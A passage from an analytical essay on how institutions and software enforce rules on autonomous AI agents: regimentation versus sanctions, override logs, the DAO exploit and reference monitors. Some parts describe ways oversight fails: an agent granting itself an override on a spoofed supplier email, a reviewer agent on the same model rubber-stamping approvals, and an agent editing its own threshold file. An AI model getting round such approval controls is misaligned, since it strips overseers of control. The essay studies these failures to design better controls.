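# Enforcement by institutions and enforcement by software: sanctions, transfers of authority and duties to halt for autonomous systems

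## What enforcement does in an institution, and what it means to build it into software

Courts, companies, sports federations and international bodies all enforce rules in much the same way, by punishing violations, taking powers away from people who misuse them and ordering activities to stop. For about thirty years, computer scientists have built versions of these mechanisms into software, at first to govern small programs that traded or negotiated with each other, and now to govern AI agents that spend money, change files and send messages for their owners. The software versions usually keep the old names, such as permission, contract, fine and suspension, but they don't necessarily serve the same functions.

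An *institution*, such as a supreme court or a purchasing department, is a lasting set of rules and roles that determines what counts as an official act, who may perform it and what follows from a violation. A *norm* is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do, which the agent can break unless something prevents it. An *AI agent* is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Its *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. A *runtime monitor* is a program that observes another program's actions as they occur and can block, change or record them. *Enforcement* includes both prevention, which stops a forbidden act from taking effect, and response, which leaves the act possible but attaches a consequence to it.

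Efforts to build institutional rules into software predate AI agents based on language models. Boer and Sileno (2018), in *Institutional Metaphors for Designing Large-Scale Distributed AI*, trace research on normative multi-agent systems, in which many independent programs interact under explicit norms, to the beginning of the 1990s. Researchers took their concepts from law, institutional economics and linguistics. They mostly wanted to describe exactly what a program should do, in terms people could still follow, and seldom aimed to model human reasoning realistically. The electronic institutions of the 1990s and 2000s drew on the same vocabulary. In a software auction house, for instance, programs took roles such as buyer or auctioneer and dealt with each other under its rules. Blockchains later added "smart contracts", programs that carry out the terms of a deal on a ledger shared by many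 computers. The participating programs remained narrow throughout this period, and Boer and Sileno could think of no multi-agent system of practical value that combined an interesting set of intelligent behaviours. A single AI agent built on a language model can now read the purchasing policy, compare suppliers, place the order and write a plausible justification for it afterwards.

### One rule, from its wording to restored standing

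Take a company with the rule "purchases over $10,000 need approval", and a buyer who orders a $14,000 machine without asking anyone.

Someone with the authority to set a rule must first state it. A rule that purchases over $10,000 need approval leaves several questions open: whose approval is needed, whether it must come before the order or before the payment, whether the amount includes tax, and whether two $7,000 invoices from one supplier on the same afternoon count as a single purchase. People in the office answer these questions from their sense of what the rule is for, but a programmer has to answer them in advance. The instruction "stop if the amount exceeds 10,000", applied to one field of one form, treats the two invoices as separate purchases, and the programmer may never have noticed making that choice.

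Next, someone has to observe the conduct. In the office, an accountant comes across the invoice, or a colleague asks where the new machine came from. In law too, ordinary participants do most of the monitoring, because, as Boer and Sileno point out, most court interventions begin when a party who feels wronged brings a case. A runtime monitor can inspect every order that passes through the purchasing system, which no accountant has time to do, but it misses orders placed by telephone.

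The invoice proves a payment of $14,000 but not yet a violation, since the manager may have approved the order in the corridor, or the handbook may contain an exception for emergencies. An official *finding of violation* settles whether someone broke the rule and who it was; a monitor's alert is at most evidence for that finding. The outcome can depend on who has to produce the evidence. Boer and Sileno distinguish regimes that reward compliance, which require proof of compliance, from regimes that punish non-compliance, which require proof of non-compliance. When monitoring is imperfect, conduct that nobody observed counts as non-compliant in a reward regime and as compliant in a punishment regime. The company can enforce its rule either way. If the accounts department releases money only against an approval slip, a buyer who has lost the slip does not get the machine. If it pays every invoice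 and audits a sample in December, the same buyer will probably face no penalty.

The institution then responds, perhaps with a reprimand, a lower spending limit or a demand for the money back. Sometimes the finding alone is enough. *The Enforcement Authority of International Institutions* (2008), a study of how international bodies confront states, notes that finding a state in breach of an obligation will often enforce that obligation. A finding can have this effect because a government has a reputation to protect, as does a buyer who hopes to become head of purchasing. A log entry recording an AI agent's violation, however, changes nothing until a person or another program acts on it.

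The buyer may appeal, arguing that the price was about to double, the manager was on a plane, and the factory had stopped. Someone who took no part in the first decision hears the appeal and can reverse the finding or soften the consequence. Appeals can also lead the company to change the rule. After several like this one, it will probably add an emergency clause. To reproduce this stage in software, designers need a way for people to submit objections, a record detailed enough to check them against, and someone with the authority to overrule the program.

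Finally, the buyer regains good standing, for example by getting the old spending limit back after six months without incident. Designers can easily forget this stage, because a revoked credential stays revoked until somebody restores it. A system that suspends an AI agent therefore needs a stated condition for ending the suspension and someone to check that the condition is met. Otherwise every suspension, including a mistaken one, is permanent by default.

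### Rules that regulate and rules that make an act official

The philosopher John Searle's distinction between two kinds of rule can explain how a manager's signature on a form becomes an approval. Some rules regulate an activity that exists anyway. A purchasing policy is one example, since people would buy machines without it. Constitutive rules create the activity they govern. *Human Social Reality and Language* gives their general form as "X counts as Y in context C". A certain move of the knight counts as check in chess, and a manager's signature on the form counts as approval in this company. Such rules can also build on one another. In Searle's example, noises count as a sentence, the sentence as a promise, the promise as a contract and the contract as a marriage. In purchasing, a click counts as a signature, the signature counts as an approval, and the approval turns a draft into an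 order that binds the company.

The two kinds of rule have different consequences when someone ignores them, which matters for enforcement. If the rule only governs conduct, a buyer who skips approval has done wrong, but the company still owes the supplier $14,000. If an unapproved form does not count as an order, the buyer has only made a failed attempt to buy something, and there may be nothing to punish. Real purchasing policies often combine the two kinds implicitly, so a programmer who turns a policy into code has to separate them.

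Software handles counts-as rules fairly well. Searle observes that most money exists physically only as magnetic traces on banks' computer disks, and a payment is a change to those records. Boer and Sileno make a similar point about computers in general, that writing a file is an institutional operation rather than a physical one and the user needs the corresponding power to perform it. But on Searle's account, a status works only as long as people collectively accept it. The word "approved" in a database binds the company only if its staff, its suppliers and, in the end, a court treat that entry as approval, and programming the database cannot create that acceptance.

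The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala have argued that counts-as rules are not a separate kind, because they reduce to rules of the form "do X", and have attempted the reduction for property. Searle rejects the reduction in his reply, *Status Functions and Institutional Facts*, objecting that theories of this type never address where the rights and duties that go with a status come from. Software designers can leave the dispute open, because even if every counts-as rule reduces to instructions about conduct, some part of the system still has to determine when an approval exists.

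An institution also needs rules about its rules. In "Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules", a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, H. L. A. Hart (1961) imagined a community that has only "primary" rules, which tell people what to do or not to do. He argued that such a community has three problems unless it is small, close-knit and in stable surroundings. Nobody can settle doubts about what the rules are. Nobody can change the rules deliberately, so they shift only as habits grow and decay. Disputes about whether someone broke a rule go on interminably. Hart's solution is to add "secondary" rules. A rule of recognition identifies the valid rules, rules of change empower someone to make and repeal them, and rules of adjudication empower someone to decide with authority that a violation has occurred. In the company, the current handbook identifies the valid rules, the finance director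 has the power to change them by raising the threshold to $15,000, and the committee that rules on the alleged emergency decides whether there was a violation.

Hart thought that lacking an official way to determine violations was a much more serious defect than lacking organised punishment, and he observed that many societies fixed the first defect long before the second. Rome, for example, had an elaborate system of litigation at a time when a successful plaintiff still had to seize the debtor or his property himself. A software project that starts with the code for blocking and fining, before it has a way to determine violations, reverses that order.

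The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* explains that, on Hart's view, a legal system exists when people generally obey the valid primary rules and officials accept the secondary rules as common standards for their own conduct. Applied to a company that runs AI agents, this view demands more of the staff than of the agents. The agents need only comply, while the administrator who could raise the threshold to $15,000 with one keystroke has to accept the rule about who *may* raise it as binding.

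### Software among the regulators of behaviour

Enforcement by officials is only one of the constraints on a buyer. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, describes four regulators of behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Law works through the threat of punishment after the fact, and so do social norms, though the punishment comes from a community instead of a government. (Lessig's "norms" are informal social rules, a narrower class than norms as defined above.) Markets regulate through price. Architecture, the physical world as people find it or have made it, regulates by making some things hard or impossible. For example, people's inability to see through walls limits their ability to snoop. The four operate together, and sometimes reinforce and sometimes compete with each other. A buyer tempted by the $14,000 machine faces the employment contract, the opinion of colleagues,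 the price, and perhaps an order form that can't be submitted until the approval field is filled in.

That grey button fits Lessig's classification of code as the architecture of cyberspace. Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, thinks the classification is only half right. Software resembles a wall in being automated (no human makes the individual decision) and immediate (it stops the act instead of punishing it later). But it is also plastic, because programmers can implement almost any system that they can describe precisely, and in this respect it is much more like law. A program can easily let through emergency orders below $20,000 on weekends, for example, which a wall cannot do. Grimmelmann therefore treats software as a regulator in its own right, with four recurring traits: it applies rigid rules rather than flexible standards, it can leave people unable to tell what is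 allowed, nobody can simply ignore it, and it is prone to sudden and severe failure. From these traits he predicted that software would suit online marketplaces, whose rules are simple and well understood, and would cause trouble in restricting the copying of digital media.

His account is two decades old and needs two amendments. First, he could safely assume that hand-written code was rigid, but a monitor that uses a language model to judge whether the factory's emergency was genuine applies something much closer to a standard, and is somewhat less predictable. Second, immediacy describes only software that prevents an action. The same purchasing system can let the order through, open a case, and lower the buyer's limit the next morning, which looks much more like law. It can also charge a fee for each late approval, as a market would, or publish a reliability score so that colleagues can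 disapprove of poor scores. Software can take the outward form of any of Lessig's four regulators, so it is easy to apply the old names to it.

### Why a shared name does not settle the matter

Boer and Sileno use the word "permission" to show how much such a transfer can lose. Operating systems commonly keep access control lists, which record the operations open to each user on each file, and engineers call these entries permissions. A user without one is *unable* to open the file, though nobody has prohibited it. In ordinary social life, permission matters in the opposite situation, where a person is able to do something but would do wrong by doing it without asking. The buyer whose company card has a limit of $50,000 is able to pay for the machine but is not allowed to. An access control list also creates no obligation in Hart's sense. He draws a related distinction between being obliged,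 as a gunman's victim is, and having an obligation, which a person still has when there is no chance of getting caught.

Even if the file stays closed either way, the difference matters in practice once actions combine. Boer and Sileno give the example of a denial-of-service attack, in which requests that the system allows one by one bring it down together. Similarly, two invoices of $7,000 can each pass the check and together defeat it. Among people, the norm still applies, because a manager can say that splitting the invoice was a way of evading approval even though the handbook never mentions splitting. A list of enabled operations provides no basis for that judgment. Boer and Sileno similarly criticize "smart contracts" because they do not assign duties and rights to parties as ordinary contracts do, and because their design leaves no way for someone's interpretation of an unforeseen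 case to correct what the code carries out.

This argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and it is not a general case against institutional software. A designer can add a rule against splitting, or have a person review odd patterns. But the argument does imply that we can't infer what a mechanism does from its label. For each mechanism, we first have to ask what it achieved among people, which conditions made it work, and whether the software supplies those conditions.

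Requiring approval for a purchase puts it in front of a second person before the company commits its money. That works if the second person has the time and information to judge the request, can refuse without suffering for it, and doesn't share the buyer's reasons for wanting the purchase. When an AI agent does the buying, a runtime monitor can hold every order above $10,000 until an approval record appears. If a manager reads the request and sometimes refuses, these conditions are met. If the record comes from a second AI agent that runs on the same language model and works from a summary the first one wrote, the log will fill up with approvals, but there may be no independent review. The same may be true of a human approver who receives 400 requests a day and has learned to click through them without reading. The monitor's code is identical in all three cases, so an auditor who reads only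 the code cannot tell them apart.

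## Preventing a violation or responding to one

A monitor that holds unapproved orders prevents a violation, while an audit followed by a lower spending limit responds to one. Either method can keep the rule in force. Prevention requires a complete description of the forbidden act before anyone attempts it. To respond, the institution must notice the act, identify who did it and have some power over that agent.

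In *Regulated MAS* (multi-agent systems), Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013) credit the philosopher Andrew Jones and the computer scientist Marek Sergot with first drawing this distinction in their field. In *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, Jones and Sergot (1995) use Imperial College's library regulations to argue that designers need a logic of obligation as soon as they have to distinguish what ought to be the case from what is the case. If a borrower ought to have returned a book on Friday but still has it on Monday, a program must represent both facts to treat the book as overdue. If borrowers could not keep books past Friday, the program would not need to represent the obligation separately.

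The literature calls prevention "regimentation". *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2007) defines it as making it impossible to violate a norm, as when a web shop will not deliver goods until the customer has consented to the card payment. The paper reserves "enforcement" for what the institution does after a violation. Bench-Capon's *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems* uses "enforcement" for making the act impossible, so a paper that recommends enforcement may mean either preventing violations or responding to them.

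Responding to violations takes more norms than preventing them. Grossi and colleagues illustrate this with an organ transplant service that may not use racial data to allocate organs. To respond to violations, the service needs a second norm telling inspectors to make random checks every two months, and a third telling someone to fine a hospital that used the data. But inspectors can skip an inspection, so those norms may need enforcing too. The authors write the step as a formula:

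Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S))

Here S is the set of norms to put in force, Regiment(S) contains the ones that the designer makes impossible to break, and Enforce adds to the remaining norms others for checking and reacting. If the designer regiments everything, nothing remains to be done. Otherwise the result is another set of norms that someone has to put in force. Human institutions stop at some level where nobody punishes a violation, as with the rulings of a supreme court. Grossi and colleagues thought one level would be enough for software, because the designer programs the enforcer and can assume that it works as intended. They added in a footnote that this would no longer hold if institutions hired outside agents as enforcers. A company is close to that situation if it has one AI agent review another's purchases and the reviewer uses a model that another firm trained.

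The choice of method also changes the activity. Grossi and colleagues compare three ways to run a chess match under the same rules. On a chess program, a player cannot move a rook like a bishop. With a flawless automatic referee, a player can make the illegal move, and might do so to distract the opponent even though the referee is certain to react. At an ordinary tournament, the referee may miss an illegal move, so a player who never cheats can earn a reputation for honesty, which nobody can do on the chess program.

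### What an electronic institution lets through

Programs in an electronic institution act by sending messages, so its designers can control what the programs do by controlling which messages arrive. *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, by Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, describes how. The designers first fix a vocabulary, a list of roles and the available kinds of speech act, such as requesting, promising and declaring. They then divide the institution's business into "scenes", such as an auction or a payment. Each scene is a graph whose nodes are the possible states of the conversation. Each arrow carries a pattern for the message that moves the conversation from one state to another, including the sender's and receiver's roles.

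A component called a governor stands between each participating program and the rest of the institution. It forwards a message only if the message matches the pattern on an arrow leading out of the scene's current state. Suppose bidding is open on a crate of fish. A buyer program bids $300, the bid matches a pattern, and the scene moves to a state in which the auctioneer can accept it. If the program selling the crate tries to bid up its own price, no arrow's pattern matches a bid from a seller, so the governor blocks the message and the bid has no effect. The governor also blocks a payment sent before anyone has won the crate. A larger map connects the scenes and determines where each role can go next, so that a winning buyer can move from the auction to the payment.

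This combines prevention with a counts-as rule, because a message outside the patterns does not count as a bid. It also gives every participant a safe environment. However, Grossi and colleagues point out that the designers have to know every possible move in advance.

Filtering works less well for obligations. A governor can stop a buyer from sending the wrong message, but it can't make a buyer who has won the crate send the right one. Aldewereld and colleagues therefore add a way to detect violations. They translate each norm into a condition on the record of messages, and the system marks a violation, written ⊥, when the condition holds. For an obligation to send message i before deadline D, the condition is:

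(there is no time T such that the agent sent i at T, and T < D) → ⊥

Once the deadline has passed, the system can evaluate this from its own log. A second kind of rule then obliges an enforcing agent to react. In the paper's example, any agent that "smokes" in a scene has broken a norm, and an enforcer must deduct 50 from its credit. The paper's full entry for a norm has five parts: the norm, the condition that counts as violating it, the mechanism for detecting that condition, the sanction and the repair. The sanction punishes the agent, while the repair restores the system. Lowering the buyer's limit is a sanction, but it leaves the order for the unapproved machine in place until a repair cancels it.

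Translating the rules takes most of the effort. For example, "The buyer must pay the seller" has to become a particular message, sent by a particular role in a particular scene, after the auctioneer has sent a message declaring the buyer the winner. The translation leaves out permissions, because an agent cannot violate them.

### Norms that the institution cannot build in

A bank can ensure that no account is ever overdrawn, because the balance is a number in its own database, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Noriega and colleagues use these two cases to illustrate that a designer can build in constraints on what the system itself contains, but can only regulate what happens outside it.

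In *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, Criado, Argente and colleagues describe encountering this boundary while building mWater, an electronic market for water rights modelled on Spanish law. One norm allows a person to draw water from a given point only with a right to it or a registered transfer. Another requires the parties to register every transfer within fifteen days, but a local norm leaves it to them to start the registration. In the paper's example, user A sells a right to user B for a fixed period, B pays, and neither registers the sale. The market's records still show A as the owner, so nothing stops A from continuing to use the water. The software cannot monitor the river either, so it can detect the problem only when somebody complains, perhaps B or a farmer downstream.

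The paper adds a grievance procedure that any participant can start after a suspected violation. For this class of norms, the institution then relies on people with a stake to report violations, as courts do, instead of detecting them automatically. This works only if someone notices the violation and is willing to report it. Two users who both profit from an unregistered transfer have no reason to complain, and the neighbour who loses water may not know why.

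Designers therefore usually combine preventing violations with responding to them. In one design that Criado and colleagues describe, the software prevents unauthorised access to the organisation's infrastructure, while sanctions enforce the obligations of those inside. In 2007, Grossi and colleagues likewise expected a typical institution to make a small number of norms impossible to violate and respond to violations of the rest. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) still divides the field into prevention and response, and notes that prevention may limit the agents' autonomy.

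### Three ways to keep two soldiers at their guns

Bench-Capon adds a further possibility, using an example from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Two machine gunners have to delay an enemy until reinforcements arrive. If both run, the enemy wins and captures them. If one runs, the deserter escapes unharmed, and the other delays the enemy long enough but dies. If both stay, they complete the mission and may both survive or both die. Each gunner most wants to avoid death but also wants to avoid capture.

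Each of the two gunners does better by running, whatever the other does. If the other runs, staying means death and running means capture. If the other stays, staying carries a chance of death and running means certain escape. Both therefore run and are captured, which Bench-Capon judges worse for them and for the army than if both had stayed.

The army can chain the gunners to their guns, which removes the option of running. It can shoot deserters, which leaves the option but makes staying the only chance of survival. Or it can use training, regimental history and loyalty to each other to change what the gunners want, until they would rather risk death than desert. Bench-Capon observes that armies try to instil such motives, and that chaining soldiers to their guns would surely violate the Geneva Convention.

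He then shows how each route changes a model of the situation, which researchers draw as a diagram of states with arrows for the actions that lead from one to another. Prevention deletes arrows, just as an online form greys out a button. A sanction keeps the existing states and arrows and adds an agent to impose the penalty, an action of imposing it, and new states in which the offender has been penalized. Changing preferences only attaches values to the arrows, so that complying with the norm becomes a reason to choose an action.

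The routes need different kinds of access. To delete an action, the designer has to control the channel through which the agent acts. To change an action's outcome, the institution needs something that matters to the agent or its principal, and this condition is hard to meet when the agent is software. To change preferences, someone needs access to the agent's internals. The company that trains a language model can attempt this, and a principal can attempt a weaker version by writing instructions. A marketplace that admits AI agents from hundreds of firms can do neither, so it must delete actions or change their outcomes.

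Another of Bench-Capon's examples shows a drawback of prevention that the gunners example does not. Two trains run on separate circular tracks that share one narrow tunnel, and they crash if they are inside at the same time. The authority wants to avoid the crash, but a driver cannot always tell where the other train is, so the norm has to forbid the action of entering the tunnel. Most entries would have been harmless, so a barrier that enforces this norm stops many safe trains for each crash it prevents. That is worthwhile in a tunnel, but blocking as many legitimate purchases for each bad one could be ruinous in a purchasing department.

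### Testing the argument for prevention

When software prevents a violation, no one suffers from it, and nobody has to investigate, accuse or punish anyone. Prevention therefore seems plainly better than responding afterwards, but this argument assumes that the rule is correct, that its terms can be stated exactly, that the system recognises every case, and that nothing of value is lost when nobody can disobey.

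Speed limits are a standard counterexample to the assumption that the rule is correct. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on institutional design, objects to prevention because a driver in an emergency may need to exceed the limit. A legislature can add an exception for emergencies, but many rules are only approximately correct by design. A company might set a purchase limit of $10,000 because a round number is easy to apply, even though the risk barely changes between $9,999 and $10,001, knowing that a manager can use judgment in cases near the limit. If a programmer implements the limit without the manager's discretion, the software enforces a stricter rule than the one the company adopted.

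Adding exceptions moves the difficulty to the assumption that terms are exact, since somebody has to define "emergency". Hart, in a later chapter of *The Concept of Law*, called the uncertainty of general words in borderline cases their open texture. In his example, a rule that forbids vehicles in a park clearly applies to a car, but it's unclear whether it applies to a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that better drafting can't remove this uncertainty, because rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not settled what they want in the cases they did not foresee. The people who banned vehicles had decided that quiet in the park mattered more than the convenience of motorists. They hadn't considered whether it also mattered more than a child's fun with a toy car, so even a perfect record of their intentions wouldn't settle whether the ban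 covers one.

Purchasing rules also have borderline cases like Hart's toy cars, such as a $900-a-month subscription that the company can cancel at any time but will probably keep for two years. On Hart's account, deciding such a case requires somebody to make a new choice about what the rule is for. A monitor based on a language model might well choose sensibly, but nobody would have given it the power to make that choice.

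The third assumption, that the system recognises every case, already failed with the cheque and the water rights. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) notes that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible. There are also formal limits on which rules a monitor can enforce, even one that can observe everything. False alarms matter just as much as missed violations. Suppose a company places 10,000 orders a year, of which 40 break its rules, and a monitor catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It will flag 38 bad orders and about 199 good ones. If a flag only opens a case, the false alarms waste some of an auditor's time, but if it blocks the order, about 199 legitimate purchases stop until somebody releases them.

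One drawback of making disobedience impossible is inconvenience. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service that rules out damaged deliveries by making the courier wait while the addressee opens each parcel. Addressees would have to stay at home, and the courier's round would take much longer. Most people would prefer a quick delivery, with the option of claiming compensation if something is damaged.

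Preventing violations can also remove useful information. An institution can learn from frequent violations that a rule no longer fits. If an agent could have overspent for a year and never did, its principal has some reason to raise its limit, as with the honest chess player's record. The principal gets no such evidence from an agent that could not overspend. Designers can recover part of this information by logging the attempts that the monitor blocked, but a greyed-out button leaves no attempts to log because nobody can press it.

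Legal scholars emphasise a different loss, the room to interpret a rule. For the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt, the need to interpret written law protects people because anyone subject to a rule can contest an official reading of it. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law that she led, places systems for turning rules into code on a spectrum from "text-driven legality" to "code-driven legalism", and looks for new problems as systems move towards the code-driven end. A driver who speeds to a hospital can argue afterwards that the limit should not have applied. If the car's software prevents speeding, the driver can still complain, but too late to help the passenger.

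Roger Brownsword, another legal scholar, calls regulation "technological management" when it changes what people can do rather than telling them what they ought to do, as a law would. He worries that people managed in this way lose the chance to do the right thing because it is right, and to refuse openly when a rule is wrong. His argument is about human beings, and an AI purchasing agent presumably loses no such chance when its owner caps its spending. But AI agents act for people, and if no agent that files tax returns can submit a doubtful claim, its user can no longer make that claim and defend it.

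### Can agents tell when to break a rule?

These objections assume that an agent free to break a rule would sometimes use that freedom well. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this by simulating ten agents driven by language models in a small town on a tile map, with traffic lights and a café. Before acting, each agent rated five things from 1 to 100: the risk of breaking the rule, what others nearby were doing, what others would think right, the benefit of breaking the rule, and how legitimate breaking it would be. To rate legitimacy, the model had to judge whether compliance would cause real harm, whether the violation was minimal, and whether some permitted action would achieve the same result. If the legitimacy rating fell below the agent's threshold, the prompt told the model to comply regardless of the other four ratings.

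In the main scenario, a fire broke out in the café, and the way out led through a red light. With GPT-4o as the model, the eight agents in the café broke no traffic rules before the fire. During the fire, they chose to break them at 81% of decision points, and they started complying again about four time steps after leaving the fire's range. They broke unrelated rules, for example by taking someone's property, at a rate of only 2%.

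Agents of an older design, without these steps, did worse both at breaking rules when the fire justified it and at following them otherwise. They violated the traffic rules at only 12% of the decision points during the fire, and some of them queued at the red light, because the older software rated events by how socially unusual they were and gave a fire about the same importance as a traffic signal. The same agents broke unrelated rules at a rate of 31%. When they were late for a meeting and scripted pedestrians jaywalked in front of them, they copied the pedestrians 58% of the time, against 4% for the new design. When Yehia and colleagues removed only the legitimacy requirement from the new design, copying rose to 39%.

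An agent that can break a rule therefore need not break it whenever that is convenient, and an explicit test of legitimacy seems to account for much of this restraint. The evidence is narrow, however. The study used rules written by hand and a single family of scenarios, without disputed emergencies or conflicting authorities, and it tested only four models, all from 2024. A kitchen fire is also about as clear as an emergency can be, whereas the difficult case in a company is a buyer who sincerely believes that a late delivery is a disaster.

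Two details of the design would also worry an institution. The legitimacy "gate" is an instruction in a prompt, and the same model produces the rating that the gate tests. Each agent's threshold also comes from its personality, so a risk-taking character needs less justification. This is realistic in a simulation of people, but a company would be unlikely to let its most impatient buyer apply the lowest standard. In another scenario, traffic officers told the agents to hold back during the fire, and the agents obeyed 94% of the time even though their own ratings favoured going. Yehia and colleagues count this as proper respect for authority, but that depends on whether the officers were right about the fire, which the experiment did not vary.

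### When prevention is worth its cost

Some harm cannot be put right afterwards. Bench-Capon notes that a library may be content to collect fines for late books, whereas no fine makes up for a train crash. A sanction can only deter irreparable harm, and some people may always be willing to accept the sanction. Deleting a company's only backup or publishing its customers' medical records also causes irreparable harm, but an unapproved order can be undone if the supplier will cancel it within a week. Designers of AI agents can sort actions in this way even when they cannot define an emergency, because it is usually much easier to tell whether an action can be undone than whether it was justified.

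Speed is a second reason to favour prevention. An employee who ignores the approval rule might place three improper orders before the audit. An AI agent with a faulty instruction can place 3,000 before anyone has read the first alert. Each order may be reversible, but the damage may build up faster than people can respond. Limiting the rate of orders helps, and it doesn't require judging whether any particular order is legitimate.

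Prevention can also treat people more equally. A manager who can waive the approval rule may do so for friends, and a confident buyer will ask for exceptions more often than a timid one. A monitor that checks for an approval record applies the same check to everyone, which is a serious argument for prevention wherever officials have abused their discretion. But the treatment is equal only in what the check measures. If a rule requires a document that foreign suppliers cannot obtain, the monitor will exclude all of them.

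These replies show that wrongly blocking an action sometimes does less harm than wrongly allowing it, depending on the action. They don't show that the rule is correct or its terms exact. For a payment of $14,000, a day's delay may cost less than a fraud. For an agent controlling a hospital's power supply, blocking a command could cause the irreversible harm.

### The DAO: code that ran as written

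The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", is an instructive example of built-in rules failing. It was an investment fund without managers on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts and has its own currency, ether. Investors bought tokens in the spring of 2016 and were to vote on which projects to finance, while smart contracts would hold and pay out the money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which later investigated the sale, put the total raised at about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million. The fund's published terms gave the code priority over any plain-English description of it.

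Investors who disagreed with the majority could leave and take their share to a new fund. The code that handled a departure moved the investor's share before setting the investor's balance to zero. In between, it called a program that the investor could control. On 17 June 2016 someone used a program that responded to this call by starting another departure. The balance had not yet changed, so the code moved the same share again and again. About 3.6 million ether, close to a third of the fund, ended up in a new fund that the attacker controlled.

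Every transfer met the conditions that the programmers had written, so by the standard of the code nobody had broken a rule. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the ether had been taken legally under the fund's own terms. But the investors thought they had agreed that each of them could withdraw a share only once. The first two assumptions of the argument for prevention had failed together. The built-in rule was wrong because the programmers had not managed to state the intended one. The fund had no official who could interpret the agreement, so the investors had nobody to take their complaint to.

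The response had to come from outside the fund. A delay in the code kept the attacker from withdrawing the ether from the new fund for several weeks, which gave the people who ran Ethereum time to debate what to do. They first considered an update that would block transactions involving the ether, but dropped it after researchers found that it would expose the network to denial-of-service attacks. On 20 July most of them adopted a new version of the Ethereum software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority rejected this as a breach of the promise that nobody could alter the ledger and kept running the old version, which survives as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

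Supporters of the reversal are right that the community corrected an obvious theft, and opponents are right that the rules held only until enough influential people lost money. The fund held about a seventh of all the ether in existence. A person who had lost $200 to the same mistake in a smaller contract could not have expected thousands of strangers to install new software to recover the money. The fund's designers had included no procedure for correcting a mistake, so the community had to improvise one in public in five weeks, without settled rules on who could vote or what would justify a reversal.

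### Overrides that leave a record

An institution can provide for such cases in advance, as hospitals have long done with patient records. The system normally denies access to staff who are not treating the patient, but it lets a doctor "break the glass" in an emergency by stating a reason. The record opens at once, the system logs who opened it and why, and someone reviews the log later, so in these cases the hospital responds to misuse instead of preventing it.

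The purchasing system could work the same way. A buyer whose factory has stopped declares an emergency, names the order and gives a reason, and the $14,000 order goes through. The override covers only that order and expires by the evening. By Friday, someone other than the buyer has to decide whether the override was justified. The reviewer could use the three questions from the PAVE study: whether waiting would have caused real harm, whether the purchase was larger than necessary, and whether a permitted alternative existed. If the same kind of emergency occurs every month, the rule is probably at fault.

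An approval rule that allows overrides works only if someone reviews the override log. Otherwise, staff will learn that they can bypass the rule by typing a few words. A company can review every override if there are ten a month, but not if there are ten thousand.

With AI agents, it also matters who can declare the emergency. An agent that reads email can receive a message from a supplier, or from someone posing as one, claiming that the factory will burn down unless the agent orders a new cooling unit within the hour. If the agent can grant itself an override because of that message, anyone who can write to it can switch off the approval rule. A person can be deceived too, but can phone the factory to check. If the company can undo an action, such as an order with a cancellation period, it might let the agent invoke the override itself, up to a fixed amount, and review the case the next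 morning. If it cannot undo the action, a later review could establish only who was to blame, so the agent should be able to request an override but not grant one.

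## Which rules a runtime monitor can enforce

If an agent can request an override but not grant one, a component outside the agent has to hold the order until a person answers. The standard design for such a component comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report that James P. Anderson wrote for the US Air Force in 1972. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them would write hostile programs. Anderson proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt a program makes to use files, devices or other programs against a list of what it may do.

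Anderson set three requirements for the monitor. First, programs must be unable to tamper with it. If a purchasing agent can edit the file that contains the $10,000 threshold, the threshold doesn't constrain it. Second, the monitor must check every access, a condition that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called *complete mediation* in 1975. A purchasing system that doesn't receive telephone orders can't check them, so it fails this requirement. Third, the monitor must be small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly. A few hundred lines of code that compare an amount with a threshold can meet this requirement, but a monitor that relies on a language model to judge whether an emergency is genuine can't, however often the model is right, because nobody can check every answer the model might give.

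Even a monitor that meets all these requirements can enforce only some rules. Which ones depends on what it can do to the program it observes.

### Stopping a program

The computer scientist Fred Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed monitors that have only one response. Such a monitor observes a program's actions one at a time, knows only the history so far, and can stop the program before its next action takes effect. Schneider proved that it can enforce only *safety properties*. The term is technical and doesn't imply that a violation is dangerous. A rule is a safety property if every violation becomes final at some point in a finite history. If P is the set of histories that the rule permits, and σ is any history, then:

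if σ ∉ P, some finite beginning of σ has no continuation in P

If a run of the program breaks the rule, the monitor has to stop it after finitely many steps. The monitor would also stop every other run that began with the same steps, because it could not distinguish them. If one of those runs would eventually have complied, the monitor would have stopped a lawful run. A monitor can therefore enforce a rule without stopping lawful runs only if every run that breaks the rule reaches a point after which no continuation complies.

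Take the rule "no sending after reading a confidential file", which is close to an example of Schneider's. The monitor for it is an automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state according to what it observes. This one needs only two states:

| Current state | Agent reads a confidential file | Agent sends a message | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
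| Nothing read | Allow, and move to "file read" | Allow | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Stop the agent | Allow |

Suppose the agent emails a supplier, opens the salary file, adds up a column and tries to email the supplier again. The first email leaves the automaton in its starting state. Opening the file moves it to the other state, and adding up the column doesn't change the state. The monitor stops the agent before the second email goes out. The monitor needs to store only whether the agent has opened a confidential file.

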